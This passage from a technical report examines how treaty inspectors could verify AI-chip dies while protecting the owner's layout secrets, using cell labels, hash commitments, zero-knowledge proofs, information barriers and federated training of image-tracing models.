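If the fab builds a NOR at every K position and a NAND at every M position, the die still passes, because all the K cells look alike and so do all the M cells. The labels only tell the inspector which cells should match. A dishonest owner could exploit this by giving a suspicious cell its own label, leaving the software nothing to compare it with. An honest chip may also have a few cell types that appear only once, so the inspector can't treat every unique label as a sign of fraud.

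One drawing of each cell type, or just the positions of its vias, would close this gap with little burden on the owner. Even then, the inspector couldn't separate the look-alike cell types that Dorschel and colleagues found.

Positions and labels also leave large parts of the chip unchecked:

- **Wiring.** The labels don't show which cells connect to each other, so a cut or rerouted wire would pass.
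- **Memories.** A memory block may appear as one large box or, as in the dataset, not at all. An inspector could compare its storage cells with one another, since they should all look alike, but would need a drawing to check the circuits around them.
- **Analogue blocks.** Circuits such as clock generators contain few repeated parts, so an inspector has almost nothing to compare without their drawings.

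A list of labels is much less sensitive than a full layout, but it still has some value to a rival. If the designer copied one finished multiplication unit thousands of times, the same arrangement of labels appears thousands of times, so anyone with the list could count the copies without knowing what any cell does. That count would be very useful to an inspector checking whether a maker has enlarged a product.

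### A security block, a floor plan or no file

An owner might disclose only a security block, but in full. The inspector could then check its cells, wiring and doping, and experts could review its design. The owner would lose little if the block came from a public design. Baker and colleagues point out that open-source projects for such hardware already exist. The owner also has to disclose the wires that leave the block and the logic they control, so that the inspector can rule out a decoy.

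A coarse floor plan shows the outline and purpose of each main block, which is enough to tell a smartphone processor from an AI chip or to notice an extra bank of multiplication units. It reveals little that a rival couldn't learn by buying one chip and photographing the die. Huang's infrared camera might even be enough for a first check against such a plan.

Without any layout file, the inspector can compare the die with a golden chip or with other samples. Baker and colleagues also suggest roughly checking a chip's claimed performance by comparing it with known devices. Otherwise, the inspector has to reconstruct the circuit from images.

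### What the images give away

Dorschel and colleagues inadvertently showed that withholding the file protects the design less than an owner might hope. The published files contain no drawings of cells, but the team recovered the via pattern of one cell type after another by combining images of its copies. The anonymous labels made this easier by showing which images to combine. Once someone recognises a single NAND gate, the labels also identify every other copy of it on the chip.

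An analyst may not even need the labels. *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images* (Zhu, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extracting a cell library from images without a reference chip. Images of the metal layers would then show how the cells connect.

The layout file is still worth protecting because, unlike images, it is exact. A rival state that obtained it would not have to reconstruct the circuit and would also have the intended doping.

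An owner who wants to keep the design secret therefore has to restrict the imaging too. Both sides could run the laboratory together, image only agreed parts of the die and destroy the rest. Without such limits, the cryptographic methods below would hide little from an inspector who takes the die away.

### Committing to a layout without handing it over

An owner can commit to the whole layout in advance and reveal small parts of it later. The method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Anyone with the file can calculate its hash, but nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

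Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea would see such a list as a set of targets. The proposed scheme lays a grid of about 151,200 points over the map and includes an entry for every point, even if nothing is there. North Korea would hash the entries, combine the hashes in pairs until one remained, and publish only that one. It could later reveal any entry without revealing the others.

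The same scheme would work for a die:

1. The owner divides the layout into tiles and adds a secret random number to each.
2. The owner hashes each tile together with its random number, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and registers that combined hash.
3. The fab makes the chips, and the inspector takes a die and seals it.
4. A random draw picks some of the tiles.
5. The owner hands over those tiles, their random numbers and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the registered one.
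6. The inspector recalculates the combined hash. If it agrees with the registered one, the inspector compares the tiles with images of the die.

As a small example, let each tile's content be a two-digit number, and let the hash of two numbers a and b be the last two digits of 31a + 17b.

| Tile | Content | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 93 | 53 |
| 2 | 45 | 26 | 37 |
| 3 | 58 | 64 | 86 |
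| 4 | 70 | 34 | 48 |

The owner combines the first two hashes, 53 and 37, which gives 72. Combining 86 and 48 gives 82, and combining 72 and 82 gives 26. The owner registers only 26.

The draw then picks tile 3. The owner hands over its content (58), its random number (64) and two other hashes (48 and 72). The inspector calculates 86 from 58 and 64, then 82 from 86 and 48, then 26 from 72 and 82, which matches the registered value. The contents of the other three tiles stay secret. If the owner had changed the content of tile 3 to 59, the inspector would have ended up with 63 instead of 26 and known that something was wrong.

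A cheat could easily find other content that also leads to 26 with two-digit hashes, but could not feasibly do so with 256-bit hashes. The scheme also stays manageable on a large die. If each tile were one field of view of the 91-beam microscope, an 800 mm² die would have about 71,000 tiles, and the owner would have to supply only 17 other hashes (544 bytes) with each opened tile.

The random numbers prevent anyone from using a tile's hash to check a guess about its content. In the example, the inspector learns the hash of tile 4 without seeing its content. If the hash covered only the content, a rival who suspected that the tile held a well-known memory block could hash that block and see whether the hashes matched.

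The draw has to come after the inspector has taken the die, so that the fab can't prepare for it. Neither side should control the draw, because an owner would steer it away from a changed tile and a spy would steer it towards the most valuable circuits. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random number generators to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty, and such a generator could choose tiles just as well.

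Two further features of Philippe and colleagues' scheme would be useful for chips. Each entry can have several levels, so that a state reveals a site's location first and its inventory later. An owner could likewise reveal a tile's cell labels first, and the full drawings only if doubts remain. Each new declaration can also include the hash of the previous one, which binds the state to the whole series. For chips, this would give inspectors a fixed record of every revision to the masks.

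Dividing a layout into tiles causes some problems that don't arise with a map of weapons sites. Wires cross from tile to tile, so an opened tile may show a wire leaving but not where it goes. A GDSII file also stores the drawing of each cell once and refers to it from many positions, so the owner would have to commit to the cell library separately.

The layout also becomes less secret with repeated inspections. If each inspection opens a random 1% of the tiles, 100 inspections of the same product will open about 63% of them. Opening the same tiles each time would avoid this, but the fab would then know which parts of the die not to alter.

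A commitment doesn't show that the unopened tiles are accurate, or even that they contain a circuit. Random openings would probably expose an owner who had falsified many tiles, just as imaging random parts of a die exposes widespread changes, but they would probably miss a single false tile. Experts also can't review unopened tiles, so a backdoor in one would stay hidden even if the die matched the layout.

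### Why a hash can't be compared with an image

An inspector who hasn't seen the layout can't check a die by hashing an image of it and comparing the result with the registered hash, because the slightest change to a file produces a completely different hash. Even two images of the same die would have different hashes, because their noise differs. An image also differs from the layout in format, and it shows rounded corners and dust that the layout doesn't have.

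A hash proves only that the owner has handed over the same tile they registered earlier. Someone or something still has to read the tile's contents to compare it with the silicon. A code that, unlike a hash, stayed the same when an image changed slightly might also stay the same when a cheat replaced one cell.

### Proving facts about a hidden circuit

Zero-knowledge proofs offer another way to keep a design secret. They let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. For chips, researchers have developed them mainly for companies that sell circuit designs, so that a seller can prove to a buyer that a design works without showing it before the buyer pays.

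*Pythia*, an early system by Mouris and Tsoutsos, lets a seller prove what a circuit does without disclosing its netlist. *zk-Sherlock*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, extends the idea to hardware Trojans. The buyer chooses test inputs, and the seller simulates the secret circuit on them and proves that it did so correctly. The software also records which gates have switched between 0 and 1. Most gates in an ordinary circuit switch after a few inputs, but a Trojan's trigger may switch only on a rare combination, so a gate that has never switched after many tests is suspicious. In one *zk-Sherlock* example, the trigger gate responds to only one of the 16 possible combinations of four inputs.

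This depends on the choice of tests, and someone who knows the method could build a Trojan from gates that switch often. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) object in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that simulation can never completely rule out malicious logic. Their protocol instead proves that a secret circuit gives the same output as a public specification for every possible input.

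In the proof, both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of outputs, and an OR gate combines the results, so the final signal is 1 if any pair differs. The prover then shows that no input can make this signal 1. Software translates the combined circuit into a logical formula and derives a contradiction from the assumption that the signal is 1. The prover demonstrates each step of the derivation without revealing the secret part of the formula.

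A dishonest prover could submit a secret "circuit" whose formula contradicts itself, and a contradiction would then follow whatever the specification was. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues' protocol also requires a proof that the secret part is consistent on its own and connects to the public part only at the inputs and outputs. The verifier learns the length of the proof and roughly how many gates the circuit has, but not how they are wired together.

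The protocol was tested on 37 small circuits, including the S-box of the AES cipher, which replaces each 8-bit number with another according to a table. Designers compete to build the S-box from fewer gates, so a good circuit is valuable even though the table is public. The proof took 83 minutes, or 29 with a faster version that reveals a little more about the proof's structure.

The time grows very quickly with the size of the circuit:

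| Multiplier | Time for the faster version |
|---|---|
| 4 by 4 bits | 20 seconds |
| 5 by 5 bits | 160 seconds |
| 6 by 6 bits | 1,455 seconds |

Each extra bit in the multiplier made the proof take eight or nine times as long. If the time kept growing eightfold per bit, an 8-bit multiplier would take about 26 hours and a 16-bit one about 50,000 years. But the computer would run out of memory long before then, as it did on some larger circuits in the tests. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a large design into modules and proving each one separately. This may work for a small security processor, but an AI chip is far beyond what they have shown.

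*BlindMarket* (2026) also hides what the verifier is checking for. The design's owner and the verifier run a joint calculation that tests whether the hidden design has a certain property. Both learn only the answer, so the owner never finds out what the property was. An inspector could use this to look for a particular kind of backdoor without telling the owner which kind.

All these methods work on netlists. A maker could prove that a netlist is harmless and then build a different chip, so an inspector would still need a proof that the netlist comes from the committed layout, and would then have to compare that layout with images of the die. Nobody appears to have tried any of this on an imaged die.

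Dorschel and colleagues' similarity score might be a good place to start because it only counts matching points. An owner could try to prove that the hidden via positions in a tile fit those in the inspector's image. But the inspector would already have the image, so the proof would mostly protect the labels and any layers the image doesn't show.

### A machine that reports only the result

The images would also have to stay hidden from the inspector to protect the rest of the layout. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem, in which an inspector has to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. Their answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only the result, such as a green or red light.

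To check a die, a sealed computer could receive the microscope images and the full layout, compare them and report only the number of mismatches. No one appears to have published a trial of this approach on a chip, and current methods would have to change first. In the Bochum method, for example, an operator looks at the images to correct the alignment and tune the software, and a person then reviews each flagged cell.

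The review need not reveal much. At the Bochum trial's false-alarm rate, a barrier that released only the pictures of flagged cells would show about 0.015% of the cells. Automating the alignment and tuning seems harder, because nobody could look at the images to find out why the software failed.

The owner would also worry that the sealed computer leaked the design, and the inspector would worry that it approved every die. Baker and colleagues warn that confidentiality-preserving technology is secure only on hardware and software that the inspector already has other reasons to trust. If the computer contained a chip from the state under inspection, the inspector would have to check that chip first.

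### Sharing software instead of images

Inspectors also need software that can trace wires and other shapes in images. Training it requires many example images that chip makers don't want to share. Two University of Florida studies tested ways to train such software without sharing the images.

The first, *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, describes two programs. One learned from images of a smart card chip to draw new layouts, and the other turned those layouts into realistic SEM images. The owner would keep both programs and all the images, and share only a tracing model trained on the artificial ones. Any training images someone extracted from that model would show circuits that don't exist.

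The study measures accuracy by dividing the area where the traced and correct shapes overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect score is 1. The model trained on 5,000 artificial images scored 0.918, only slightly better than the model trained on 350 real images, which scored 0.904.

The comparison was not quite fair to the real images. Both models went through their training images 20 times in batches of 64, so the first was adjusted about 1,580 times and the second only about 120. The test may also have been too easy, because some of the test images probably showed circuitry that also appeared in training. All 505 original images came from one picture that could fit only about 67 of them without overlapping, so they must overlap heavily.

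To test for leaks, the researchers looked for the artificial layout most similar to each real one. The closest pair on the metal layer scored only 0.60, where 1 means identical. This rules out exact copies, but the search compared images pixel by pixel, so it could have missed a copy that was shifted sideways. The study also covers only one chip and one set of microscope settings. Because the owner trains the model and could train it to miss a certain change, the inspector would have to test it on images with known alterations before relying on it.

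The second study, *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), tried federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their images. Each trains a copy on its own images and sends the updated model to a central server, which averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. The study simulated up to nine participants with ten images each.

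| Training | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 10 | 0.935 |
| Nine participants, federated | 90 | 0.955 |
| All images in one place | 90 | 0.957 |

Federated training therefore achieved nearly all the benefit of pooling the images. However, the images were artificial and showed only one type of layer at the 32 nm node, and each participant received a similar selection. Real chip makers use different processes and microscopes, which would make a shared model harder to train.

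Lee and colleagues also found that the updates can reveal the images. The server knows the model's internal settings, called weights, before and after each participant's training. From these it can estimate the gradient, the direction in which the private images pushed the weights:

gradient ≈ (old weights − new weights) / learning rate

The learning rate is the size of each training step. The server then starts with a random image and adjusts it until it produces the same gradient. In 100 attempts, the recovered images had an average structural similarity of 0.29 to the originals, where 1 means identical. These copies are poor, but Lee and colleagues consider even the worst recognisable, and a partial image may reveal which process a maker uses.

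The attack had an advantage because each participant trained on a single image before sending an update, and updates based on many images are harder to reverse. Participants could also add noise to their updates or encrypt them so that the server can read only the total. Lee and colleagues list these defences but did not test them.

### Secrecy or full access?

Owners have good reasons to resist full disclosure. A leading chip design is worth a lot of money, and a treaty might require a company to show it to inspectors from states whose own companies compete with it. The layout could also help an attacker find weaknesses in chips already in use. Lee and colleagues expect chip companies to avoid even indirect exposure of their designs.

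Baker and colleagues think that disclosure may harm a design's owners less than it seems. Wider scrutiny could give customers more confidence in a product's security, and AI tools could help reviewers find its flaws. They also cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design data for leading AI chips. If so, the owners have fewer secrets left to protect.

These arguments are reasonable but incomplete. A stolen design helps whoever stole it, but disclosure under a treaty could give the design to many more states, and may also cover newer products that nobody has stolen yet. The tools that help reviewers find flaws would also help attackers. A better argument for disclosure is that any state able to buy a chip can image it, so secrecy mainly delays other states from learning the layout.

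Whether an inspector needs the full layout depends on what they are checking. A floor plan is enough to confirm that a die is the declared product. An inspector looking for changed cells needs the cells' positions and labels and a drawing of each cell type. Only a search for backdoors in the design requires the complete layout of the circuits concerned, because a few gates in an undisclosed area could hide a backdoor.

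An agreement could therefore set a different level of disclosure for each part of a chip. The owner would disclose the security circuits and everything they control in full, and provide labels and cell drawings for the other digital areas. For the remaining layers and blocks, the owner would register a commitment and open tiles at random. A rival would still learn how many cells the chip has and where they are, but would have to work out most of the wiring from images. The inspector would have to accept that a small backdoor could remain in parts nobody outside the company had reviewed.
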